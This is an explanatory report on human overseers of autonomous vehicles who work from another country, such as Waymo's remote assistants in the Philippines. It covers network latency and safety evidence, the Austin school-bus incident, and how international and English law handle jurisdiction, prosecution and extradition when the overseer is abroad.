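# Human oversight of autonomous systems across borders and the problem of jurisdiction

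## What is cross-border human oversight, and why does it raise a problem of jurisdiction?

Cross-border human oversight means that a person in one country supervises an automated system that acts in another. On 4 February 2026, Mauricio Peña, the chief safety officer of Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, told a US Senate committee that some of the people who assist its cars work in the Philippines. He was answering a question from Senator Edward Markey (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Peña's *Written Testimony* (2026) had not mentioned these workers.

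Traffic law developed on the assumption that the driver sits in the vehicle. When that driver hits someone, the mistake, the injury and the person to blame are all in one place, covered by the same state's police, courts and statutes. If the person who made the mistake was overseeing the vehicle from another country, the injury and the suspect are in different states. The same separation can occur with aircraft, ships and AI models. How much it matters depends partly on what the overseer does. An overseer is anyone who controls, advises, monitors or reviews an automated system, whatever their job title.

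### Kinds of oversight

Real-time control is the most direct kind of oversight. A person outside the vehicle, called a remote driver, does some or all of the driving over a wireless link. *Remote Driving* (2022), an issues paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, says that anyone who steers, brakes, releases a brake or accelerates is driving, even if a machine does everything else. English courts had already taken about as broad a view, and one held that a drunk man was driving when he released the parking brake and rolled 30 feet with the steering locked. Car-hire firms have tried using remote driving to deliver empty cars to customers. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says Tesla told the senator's staff that its remote operators can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

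With advice on request, the automated system keeps driving and a remote assistant helps when the system signals for it. The Law Commission borrows an example from SAE International, an engineering standards body, in which a car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Waymo described its own arrangement in a letter of 17 February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published. On that description, the assistant never drives, because the car starts the exchange and the driving system determines whether to use the assistant's reply.

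The description may understate the assistant's influence, because advice can determine what a car does. In one incident, US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant. The report by Markey's office does not give the assistant's location. All seven companies that the office questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so nobody outside them can work out how often cars reject bad advice.

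Monitoring with a power to stop is different again, because the overseer may do nothing for hours. Small delivery pods in Milton Keynes travel along the pavement by themselves while people watch over them and can take control. The Law Commission asks whether the watching is necessary. If a vehicle is safe only because someone is ready to brake, that person is a driver. If it is safe anyway, a nervous passenger who presses a stop button is not, so long as the button merely asks the system to halt when it can. One odd result is that a monitor who never touches a control could carry a driver's full legal duties, while an assistant who answers requests all day carries none of them. (These were working definitions for a consultation, and other countries draw the line elsewhere.)

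In the two remaining kinds of oversight, the overseer is not present, even remotely, when the system acts. A reviewer checks decisions the system has already made. A content moderator, for instance, looks at a post that an automated filter has removed and decides whether to restore it. The reviewer can reverse the decision but cannot stop its first effects. A labeller works before the system is used, marking cyclists in photographs or ranking a chatbot's answers so that a developer can train a system on the results. It is debatable whether labelling is oversight, but it is included here because labels are one way human judgment enters the system before use, and because a labeller's mistake can do harm in a country the labeller has no connection with. Tracing that harm back to one person would be very hard, since a developer mixes each label with many others.

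### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people and events. International lawyers divide it into three kinds. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to make the state's law apply to a person or an act. Adjudicative jurisdiction is a court's authority to hear a case. Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to arrest, search, inspect or seize. Most of the problems with overseers abroad arise because a state can have one kind of jurisdiction without the others.

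Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, explain how the limits differ. The three scholars were co-reporters for the jurisdiction sections of the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. To prescribe, they write, a state needs a "genuine connection" with the matter it wants to regulate. Three connections matter most for an overseer:

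- Territory where the act begins. A state may regulate persons, property and conduct inside its borders.
- Territory where the act takes effect. A state may also regulate conduct elsewhere that has "a substantial effect within its territory", in the Restatement's words as reproduced in a casebook on H2O, an open publishing platform. The older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* went further and included conduct that someone only intended to have such an effect.
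- Nationality. A state may regulate what its own citizens do abroad. Some states also claim authority when the victim is their citizen, though that ground has a more disputed history.

When a Filipino assistant in the Philippines sends advice to a car in Phoenix, the Philippines can regulate the assistant on the grounds of territory and nationality, the United States can do so on the ground of effects, and both claims can hold at once. Markey's office warned that overseas operations "may be subject to foreign laws and standards" in place of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. As a statement of international law, this is probably too strong, because American rules could also apply if Congress or a regulator wrote them to cover operations abroad. It is harder to say what an American official could do if someone in the Philippines broke those rules.

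Dodge and colleagues argue that international law restricts courts less than it restricts legislators. They find that, apart from immunities such as those that protect foreign states from being sued, customary international law does not limit which defendants a court may summon. French courts can take a case because the plaintiff is French, and American courts can take one because somebody handed the defendant the papers during a short visit. Other governments do not protest that such practices are illegal, but they decline to enforce the resulting judgments. Dodge and colleagues were defending their own text against Austen Parrish, a law dean who thought that international law constrains states whatever form their power takes. Even if Dodge and colleagues are right, an injured person may win a claim against a foreign overseer in a court at home and then hold a judgment that no foreign court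 will enforce.

Enforcement is the most strictly limited of the three, because it stops at the border unless the other state agrees. Even if Arizona's law clearly covered a crash, its police could not enter a remote operations centre in the Philippines, question the staff and take the computer logs. They would need the Philippine authorities to act for them or let them in. Without such consent, a state can reach what the company keeps on its territory, namely its cars, depots and permission to operate. AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo took its cars off US freeways in November 2026 after a ban in California, which did not need any foreign government's agreement.

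### The *Lotus* case

A shipping accident is the standard illustration of the gap between applying law and using force. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch during the collision, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A criminal court in the city sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France objected that only French courts could try a French officer for something done aboard a French ship, and the two governments took the dispute to The Hague.

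In the Permanent Court of International Justice's *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), the judges split evenly and the president's casting vote decided for Turkey. The Court said that, unless some custom or treaty allows it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". But it held that this did not stop Turkey from applying its law, at home, to something that had happened elsewhere. Demons's negligence began on the *Lotus* but caused deaths on the *Boz-Kourt*, and for this purpose the Court treated a ship like the territory of the country whose flag it flies. Because the negligence and the deaths were elements of one offence, each country could prosecute the whole of it, which lawyers call concurrent jurisdiction.

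The Court also gave an example of a prohibited act, in the English text that Jeutner (2025) reprints in *The Aesthetic Authority of Law*. If a warship at the scene sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence, that would "undoubtedly be contrary to international law". Turkish police, by contrast, acted after the *Lotus* had docked, and arrested Demons only once he was on Turkish soil.

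Parts of the *Lotus* judgment have not lasted. States reversed its result for ship collisions by treaty, first in 1952 and now in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so only the ship's flag state or the accused's own state may prosecute over a collision on the high seas. Few lawyers would still accept the Court's broader suggestion that a state may extend its law abroad wherever no rule forbids it; Dodge and colleagues say practice has moved to the "genuine connection" test. Serdy (2026) defends the decision on the narrower ground that a state may prosecute when one element of the offence occurred in a place under its jurisdiction. Serdy cites a 2020 arbitration over two Indian fishermen shot dead from an Italian merchant ship. The tribunal found that the shooting was not an incident of navigation, so the treaty rule did not apply, and that India and Italy both had jurisdiction. The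 treaty rule would not apply to a car on a public road either. The part of *Lotus* that matters most here, the ban on using force abroad without consent, is not in dispute.

One of France's arguments is relevant to remote assistants today. France said that the punishment that matters to a ship's officer is losing the certificate that lets him command, and that only his own country can take it away. The Court replied that Turkey had brought a criminal prosecution, not a disciplinary case, which was a fair answer in 1927. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. They must hold a driving licence that the Philippine authorities recognise but do not need an American one, so an American state would usually have no licence to suspend.

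### A hypothetical case

A driverless taxi in country A stops behind a parked lorry and sends a request for help to an overseer in country B. The overseer looks at the camera images and advises the car that it can pass. The advice is bad because a pedestrian is stepping out from behind the lorry. The car follows the advice and injures the pedestrian. The overseer is a citizen of B who has never been to A and works for a contractor in B. The contractor supplies staff to a company in country C that designed the driving system and runs the taxi service.

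This scenario is plausible. Waymo told Markey that it supervises its Philippine assistants through "vendor partners" and that it will keep a mix of local and international staff as it expands worldwide. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported in August that mapping and tests with specialist drivers at the wheel would begin within weeks. If assistants in the Philippines ever helped cars in Germany, A would be Germany, B the Philippines and C the United States.

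Several people and firms might have to answer for the injury, and they are not all within reach of the same state.

| Who might be answerable | Possible fault or duty | Which state can reach them directly |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer | Gave careless advice | B. A can act only if the overseer travels there or B cooperates. |
| The contractor | Trained or supervised the overseer badly | B. A can reach only property that the contractor has in A. |
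| The company | Designed a car that accepted the advice, or chose an unsafe way to staff the service | C. A can reach the company's cars, money and operating permit in A. |
| A local subsidiary or permit holder, if A requires one | Failed in duties attached to the permit | A |
| The car's insurer | Must pay under the policy or A's insurance law | A, if the insurer has an office or assets there |

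Country A has the strongest interest in the case, and its law can plausibly cover everyone in the table on the effects ground, but its police cannot arrest anyone in B or C. B can question the overseer immediately, but the victim is not in B, and B may have no law about advising cars on foreign roads. The evidence is also spread across the three countries. The car and the witnesses are in A, the overseer is in B, and the record of what passed between the car and the overseer may be on the company's servers in C.

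Each party can also blame someone else. The overseer can say that the car was supposed to refuse unsafe advice, the contractor that it followed the company's instructions, and the company that the contractor ran the shift. If the overseer had been steering, A's prosecutors could at least name a driver, though that driver would still be in B. If the fault had come from a label that someone in B attached to a photograph two years earlier, the prosecutors might never find out who attached it.

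## Does distance make human oversight worse?

In the hypothetical case of the taxi and the lorry, the overseer's mistake had nothing to do with being abroad, since someone in an office beside the road could have missed the same pedestrian in the same images. In the best-documented American case of bad remote advice, the assistant was also in the United States, in Michigan. Distance does lengthen the delay on the connection, which is a serious problem for anyone steering a car remotely but matters much less to someone responding to a request from a stopped car.

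### The Markey investigation

On 3 February 2026, the day before Peña told the Senate committee about the Philippines, Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked where the companies' assistants work, what qualifications they hold, how slow the connection is and how often they intervene.

The companies gave different reasons for refusing to answer the last question. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, wrote only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility replied that companies do not measure this in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and added that the raw count of requests is "not material", because the car usually resolves the problem itself before anyone replies. That may be true,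 but outsiders cannot check it without the withheld figures. Motional disclosed slightly more. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, against about 6% now, but it did not disclose the total number of interactions.

Waymo is the only one of the seven with assistants overseas. In Waymo's letter, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time. Half of the assistants work in two Philippine cities, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a fleet size of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. The cars drive about four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles of driving an hour for each assistant on duty.

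Estimating each assistant's workload from this is hard without knowing how often the cars ask for help. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) reports that Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi business, confirmed that its cars needed human assistance every four or five miles. At that rate, each Waymo assistant would receive 70 to 85 requests an hour. The real number is probably lower, since McNamara wrote that requests per mile have fallen materially. The staffing figure is also getting old, as *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the fleet at 4,488 vehicles at the end of November.

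McNamara also said that Waymo's Philippine staff need, besides their local driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English (level B2 on the European scale). Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places where the cars drive, and retrains them every six months. An Event Response Team, whose members are all in the United States, handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. McNamara did not explain why, but Waymo evidently does not treat the two locations as interchangeable for its hardest tasks.

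The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objected most strongly to the licence policy. None of the other six companies has a similar one, although Motional exempts a few people whose disabilities prevent them from getting a licence. The office argued that a foreign licence does not show that its holder knows American road rules. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns what the assistant knows, and a company could address it by making its Philippine staff pass an American test. Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to investigate, but conceded that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe". Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that he was also preparing legislation.

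### The extra delay

Latency is the delay between an event at the car and its appearance on the overseer's screen, or between the overseer sending a command and the car receiving it. Markey asked for average and worst-case figures. The replies, including later correspondence with his staff, were incomplete.

| Company | Where the assistants work | One-way latency disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
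| Waymo, domestic | Arizona and Michigan | 150 ms (median) |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Waymo, overseas | Two cities in the Philippines | 250 ms (median) |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | None |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | None |

McNamara told Markey that physical distance is "significantly less important than network distance", by which he presumably meant the route the data takes and the equipment along it. Markey's office replied that Waymo's figures undermine this, because the overseas delay is two-thirds longer than the domestic one.

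McNamara's evidence was that Waymo's American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. This is weak evidence about latency across an ocean. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so 1,000 miles adds only 8 milliseconds, which would not show in a figure rounded to 150 milliseconds. The Philippines is about 11,000 kilometres from California, and light needs roughly 55 milliseconds to cover that distance in fibre, even if the cable runs straight. About half of Waymo's extra 100 milliseconds is therefore a physical minimum. McNamara has a point about the other half, which depends on cable routes and switching equipment.

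The other companies' figures also give him some support. Motional's images take longer to reach Las Vegas than Waymo's take to reach the Philippines, and May Mobility's worst case, at its own headquarters, is double Waymo's overseas median. The comparison is rough, since the companies may not all be timing the same thing. Waymo also supplied medians when Markey had asked for the worst case, which would be more useful for judging the risk.

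A delay of 100 milliseconds matters more when the car is moving. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time. A remote driver faces the delay twice, because the image has to reach the driver and the braking command has to travel back to the car. If each direction took Waymo's median time, the car would go 4 metres before its brakes responded with the domestic link and 6.7 metres with the Philippine one, plus the distance it covered while the driver reacted. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

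A stopped car covers no distance while it waits for advice, but the people around it keep moving. The assistant's thinking time is much longer than the network delay. McNamara put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". If it is five seconds, a pedestrian can walk about 7 metres in that time, and the extra fifth of a second for a round trip to the Philippines adds less than 30 centimetres. The advice is out of date when it arrives, wherever the assistant sits, so the pedestrian's safety depends on whether the car checks the road again before it moves. Zoox told Markey that its cars do this and would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Markey's office said that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

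The two companies that described something closer to driving allow it only at low speeds and within the United States. Tesla's remote operators can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and they can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Even at that speed, the car would travel only about 90 centimetres during an extra 200 milliseconds of delay. Waymo has a tool that only its American response team may use, for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February, Waymo had never used it outside training.

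Philip Koopman, a researcher on autonomous-vehicle safety, doubts that advising a car can be clearly separated from driving it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argued that providing "one additional input" can be enough to make someone a driver, even without an accelerator pedal. His argument has some force when a car is stopped and a one-word answer sets it moving.

### The Austin school bus

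At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied, and there was no crash.

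This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents. The board is investigating the incident together with similar ones in Austin (investigation HWY26FH007). The latest findings on its page, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), date from 3 March, are preliminary and do not include a probable cause.

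Markey's office, citing the same page four weeks later, said the incident raised questions about whether the assistant held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The assistant's location in Novi largely answers both questions, because staff there use Waymo's faster domestic link and presumably hold American licences. Delay is also an unlikely explanation because the car had been standing long enough for four other vehicles to pass. The NTSB has not disclosed what the assistant could see.

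The case also shows a weakness in the assurance that cars reject bad advice. McNamara wrote that a Waymo car is designed to refuse suggested paths that are unsafe in real-time conditions. The software can check a suggested path against the objects that the sensors detect. Checking an answer about what those objects are is much harder, especially if the question arose because the software was unsure.

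The software was a problem as well as the human advice. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles over school buses in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect that could let a car that had stopped for a bus set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm. Waymo said that every affected car had the new software by mid-November, so the car on East Oltorf Street should have had it. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the recorded violations came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. It is unclear how many involved an assistant. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according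 to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

A second investigation also involved an assistant in Novi. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that the assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Novi is roughly 3,000 kilometres from Santa Monica. An assistant in the same country as the car can still be far from the road, and may never have seen it.

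### Delay in remote-driving experiments

Most of the experimental evidence concerns people who steer, so it applies to remote assistants only indirectly.

Musicant and colleagues had 29 students drive a simulated urban route with pedestrian crossings, traffic lights and vehicles to overtake. Each student drove it once with a 50-millisecond delay and twice with a 150-millisecond delay, and one of the 150-millisecond runs added a display that predicted the car's true position. The longer delay did not significantly worsen performance or raise the workload students reported, and the predictive display did not help. The students steered and braked slightly more sharply at 150 milliseconds. With only 29 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

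This result is less reassuring about overseas driving than it looks. The simulator's 150 milliseconds was the whole delay between a command and the visible response, whereas Waymo's figures cover one direction. Doubling Waymo's medians gives a round trip of about 300 milliseconds for the American centres and 500 for the Philippine ones. (That is only an estimate, because commands can travel faster than video, as Motional's figures show.)

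Drivers do much worse with a delay of 500 milliseconds. In a simulator study by Brudnak that Musicant and colleagues summarise, this delay cut speed by 30% and raised deviation from the intended path by 148%. A predictive display recovered most of the lost speed but left the deviation about 60% above its level without delay. An earlier experiment by Musicant, Botzer and Shoval, on simulated roads between towns, found that sharp steering became more common as delay rose from 50 to 150 milliseconds, and more common still at 250. Someone steering a car from the Philippines over a connection like Waymo's would probably drive noticeably worse than someone steering it from Arizona. None of the seven companies told Markey that it has people steer cars from the Philippines.

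Other handicaps begin as soon as the person leaves the vehicle, however far away they are. In their review of earlier research, Musicant and colleagues write that remote drivers depend on camera images, cannot feel the car accelerate or brake, and have more trouble spotting hazards. A driver who switches between vehicles has to make sense of a new scene each time, sometimes under time pressure. Musicant and colleagues also mention a concern that people who are not physically present may feel less responsible for what the car does.

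Switching is probably the most serious of these for a remote assistant. As McNamara describes it, an assistant spends a few seconds on one car's question, then returns to a pool to wait for the next car, which may be in a different city. But unlike a person monitoring with a stop button, the assistant does not have to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens.

### Training, local knowledge, workload and network quality

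The clearest evidence on training comes from remote drivers who were close to their cars. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 trainees at Vay, a company that delivers hire cars by remote driving and employs Hans. The trainees sat in Las Vegas and drove real cars around the city in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 miles an hour. A safety driver in each car could take over.

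Over 14,292 kilometres, the safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of the remote driver's mistakes, or about once every 78 kilometres. Hans and Adamy excluded interventions caused by technical faults or other road users. Mistakes were most frequent in a trainee's first 200 kilometres and became significantly rarer with experience. Typical mistakes were braking late for traffic signs and responding impatiently to other traffic. Every trainee held an American licence and had driven for at least two years, so neither a local licence nor a desk in the same city prevented the early mistakes.

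Vay's training covers both the equipment and the particular area, including places where the mobile signal is weak. Hans and Adamy cite earlier work showing that drivers who know the roads can anticipate dangerous spots and concentrate on the driving. People who live in a city probably pick up some of this knowledge without trying, so distance does matter to that extent. But an assistant in Novi has no more everyday experience of Austin's streets than one in Manila. The Novi assistant probably does have long familiarity with American school buses, but that was not enough on East Oltorf Street.

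Workload and fatigue depend on how a company runs its shifts. Aurora's assistants, all in the United States, work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's assistants work for under seven hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. An overseas centre could help with fatigue. When it is 9 p.m. in Phoenix, it is noon the next day in Manila, so staff there could cover the American night during their own afternoon. If they cover the American day, they work through the night. Waymo has not told Markey which centre covers which hours.

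Network quality also depends only partly on distance. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier findings that remote drivers cope better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones. Much of the variation can arise on the mobile link between the car and the nearest mast, which domestic and overseas assistants both rely on. A good undersea cable might add a longer but steadier delay.

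Some of the delay comes from the vehicle rather than the network. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), a test of remote driving over a 5G connection, the car took up to 750 milliseconds to follow a steering command. The researchers attributed this delay largely to the vehicle's own control system, and considered the car safe to drive remotely only below 20 kilometres an hour. The figure comes from about 250 seconds of driving in one prototype, but it is several times the 100 milliseconds at issue between Waymo and Markey.

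None of these experiments compares the mistakes of overseers doing the same job in different countries. Neither Waymo nor Markey's office cited a study that does. Markey's office argued that greater distance raises the risk of lags and disruptions, but the source it cited is a data-centre company's web page about network latency. Waymo pointed to a 2025 audit of its remote assistance programme by TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, which checked the programme's training and practices against an industry guideline. As McNamara described it, the audit did not compare error rates by location.

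Waymo could probably compare its American and Philippine assistants itself. It logs every interaction, scores its assistants on correctness and speed, and sends each request to an available person with the right certification. When both countries handle a type of request and both are on duty, chance should largely determine whether it goes to Michigan or Manila. Waymo would have to limit the comparison to those types of request, because the American response team takes the hardest cases and a simple average could make the Philippine centres look better than they are.

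## Can a remote driver in another country be prosecuted or sued?

A remote driver abroad who injures someone in England has probably committed an offence there, and the victim can probably sue in an English court. Convicting the driver or collecting damages is much harder. If the person abroad only advised the car, as in the hypothetical case of the taxi and the lorry, prosecutors may not have a suitable offence to charge.

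After developers suggested they might drive vehicles on British roads from Estonia or Belarus, where costs may be lower, the Law Commission examined whether a remote driver abroad could be prosecuted in England and Wales. To follow its analysis, suppose for now that country A is England and the overseer in country B was steering the taxi.

### Where the offence happens

Driving offences depend on how a vehicle moves on the road or what condition it is in, so the Law Commission thought that someone who drives dangerously on an English road from a desk abroad commits the offence in England. English courts can try a crime if "a substantial part of the offence" took place in the country, a test they adopted in a 2004 fraud case, *Smith*. Crown Prosecution Service guidance leads to the same answer, because it favours prosecuting where most of the criminality or the loss occurred. When the Law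 Commission published its advice to government in February 2023, no court had tested the point on a remote driver.

The nearest precedent is about a lorry tyre. In June 1968 a Scottish lorry was travelling at 50 miles an hour on the M6 near Warrington when its worn front tyre burst. It crossed the central reservation and killed six members of one family in a car. Robert Millar, the managing director of the haulage firm, was in his office near Glasgow, 200 miles away. Commercial Motor's *Haulier jailed for blown tyre disaster* (1969) reports that a court in Liverpool sent him to prison for nine months and fined his company £750. The driver, Anthony Hart, who said he had asked for a new tyre before setting out, got a £25 fine and a year's driving ban. The judge told Hart that he was less to blame than his employer. (The Law Commission says Hart admitted the offence, but the trade paper reported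 at the time that he had pleaded not guilty.)

The charge against Millar was "counselling and procuring" Hart's offence, which roughly means encouraging it or bringing it about. On appeal, his lawyer argued that any counselling or procuring must have happened in Scotland, outside the English court's jurisdiction. Commercial Motor's *Haulier loses appeal against imprisonment* (1969) reports that Lord Justice Fenton Atkinson held that Millar had ordered a trip through England and was responsible there for its natural consequences. By the same reasoning, a manager in B who knowingly puts a drunk remote driver on shift could be guilty of an offence in England.

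*Robert Millar (Contractors) Ltd* is less useful against a manager who was merely careless, because the prosecution said that Millar must have known about the tyre. *Regina v Roberts and George* was a 1996 appeal by a lorry driver and his employer after a wheel came off and killed someone. The court held that a defect had to be obvious "at first glance" and that negligence was not enough. A manager who failed to notice an unreliable video link would probably escape conviction.

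Millar was guilty of procuring an offence that Hart committed. If a car drives itself and the overseer only assists, nobody has committed a driving offence, so there may be no offence for the manager to have procured. The English courts could also reach Millar easily, because Scotland and England belong to the same state.

### Breath tests, interviews and records

If witnesses see a taxi weaving across the road and the driver is inside, a police officer can demand a breath test within minutes. The Law Commission thought this would be impossible with a driver abroad, because the police could not identify the person and arrange a test before the alcohol wore off. English police have no power to demand a sample in country B. The police in B might also lack this power if their drink-driving law covers only people driving on B's roads.

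Employers could do some of the testing. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, 45% of its remote assistants take a random drug and alcohol test every three months, and the company also tests on reasonable suspicion. A prosecutor might be able to use the result of such a test, but only if a supervisor became suspicious in time. An employee who refuses a company test risks dismissal, whereas refusing a police test is an offence in England.

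The police could ask the overseer to answer questions by video. If the overseer declined, the police would need mutual legal assistance, the formal system by which one state gathers evidence for another. A prosecutor or court in A sends a letter of request to a designated authority in B, describing the suspected offence and the evidence it wants. The authority checks the request against any treaty and B's law. If it agrees, B's police or courts question the witness or seize the records under their own procedures and send A the results. This often takes months, and B can refuse, for example because the conduct is not a crime there.

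The hypothetical case might need two such requests, one to B for the overseer and the contractor's shift records, and another to C for the company's data. With a company like Waymo, the request to C would probably produce more, since the company has logs of each exchange as well as the photographs, police reports and sensor logs that its response team collects after a crash. The company could also hand these over voluntarily or because its operating permit required it to, but none of this material would show whether the overseer had been drinking.

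### Extradition

If the evidence were good enough to charge the overseer, England would have to ask B to arrest and surrender a person who may never have set foot in England. Britain has extradition arrangements with many countries under agreements such as its trade agreement with the EU, a 1957 European convention and bilateral treaties, and it can make a one-off request where no treaty exists. The Law Commission warned that extradition would cause delay and expense and that some countries might refuse.

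Extradition usually requires an act that is a crime in both countries and carries a possible sentence of at least a year in prison. If the pedestrian's injury in the hypothetical case is serious, the remote driver could be charged with causing serious injury by careless driving, which carries up to two years in prison in England. B would need a comparable offence. Careless driving that hurts nobody carries only a fine, so it would normally fall below the threshold, as would speeding.

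Some countries also refuse to hand over their own citizens. Germany and France, among others, gave notice that they would not surrender theirs to Britain under the post-Brexit arrangements. A country that refuses can sometimes prosecute the person itself, but its traffic code may not apply to driving on an English road.

The Law Commission illustrated the danger with the death of Harry Dunn, a 19-year-old motorcyclist. In August 2019 Anne Sacoolas, an American driving on the wrong side of the road, killed him outside a US military base in Northamptonshire. The United States refused to extradite her, citing diplomatic immunity, and the case was still unresolved when the Commission published its issues paper in June 2022.

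The case ended that December with a conviction and no extradition. The judge's sentencing remarks, in Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Sacoolas* (2022), record that Sacoolas pleaded guilty by video link on 20 October to causing death by careless driving. The judge had allowed the link because she thought it was in the public interest for Sacoolas to be able to enter a plea. She could not compel Sacoolas to come to London for sentencing, and ITV News' *Harry Dunn's killer Anne Sacoolas says she 'thinks about him every day'* (2022) reported that Sacoolas's employer, the US government, had advised her not to. The judge imposed eight months in prison, suspended for a year, and a 12-month driving ban.

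An English court can therefore convict someone who stays abroad, at least if they choose to take part. If the judge had ordered immediate imprisonment, Britain would have needed American cooperation again. An ordinary remote driver would have no diplomatic immunity, but would be harder for the police to identify because the driver would not be at the scene of the crash.

A driving ban would also have less effect on someone who lives outside Britain. The Law Commission gave the example of someone in Albania remotely driving a car in Birmingham. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, Britain must recognise an Albanian licence until its holder becomes normally resident in Britain. Someone who drives from Albania is unlikely ever to do so. An English court could ban that driver from British roads, but it would rely on the employer to enforce the ban.

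### The responses to the Law Commission

The Commission asked whether Britain should prohibit remote driving from abroad. Most respondents thought it was not feasible without international agreements. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, which represents the car industry, said there was "neither international regulation nor consensus" on remote driving. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety went further and said driving from abroad "could be catastrophic from a safety point of view". Its concerns included drivers' qualifications, unreliable connections and liability after a crash.

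A few respondents thought the problems were manageable. Starship, which runs delivery robots, suggested licensing the company and having it keep some physical presence in Great Britain. Another company, Trilvee, proposed a licensed operator, extra training in British road signs and driving on the left, and clear liability in a country where Britain could take legal action or obtain extradition.

The Law Commission sided with the majority and recommended a ban, with exceptions for countries that agree to help enforce British rules. Starship's and Trilvee's suggestions would make it easier to fine or sue a company, but they would not get a driver in Estonia breath-tested within the hour. The Commission's case for a ban is most convincing for problems like this.

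### What changes if the overseer only gave advice

In the original hypothetical case, the overseer only advised the taxi. The Commission's comparison shows that this greatly affects the possible charges under English law.

| Result of the mistake | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies | Causing death by dangerous driving (maximum life) or by careless driving (five years) | Gross negligence manslaughter (maximum life), but only for "truly exceptionally bad" conduct |
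| Someone is seriously injured | Causing serious injury by dangerous or careless driving | No equivalent offence; possibly a health and safety charge (two years) |
| Nobody is hurt | Dangerous or careless driving, speeding and many lesser offences | Possibly a health and safety charge |

If the pedestrian had died, prosecutors could consider gross negligence manslaughter. They would have to prove, among other things, that there was a serious and obvious risk of death when the assistant gave the advice. The courts have held that a risk is not obvious if only further investigation would have revealed it. An assistant who failed to look for people behind the lorry would therefore be hard to convict, although a remote driver who made the same mistake could easily be guilty of causing death by careless driving.

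Prosecutors would also have to prove that the advice caused the death. The Commission cites a case about an explosion at a wood mill that killed four people. Experts identified four possible causes, including a machinery fault unconnected with the managing director's alleged negligence. The judge stopped the manslaughter case against the director because the jury could not rule out that fault. A remote assistant's lawyer could make a similar argument about the car's software, which was supposed to reject unsafe advice.

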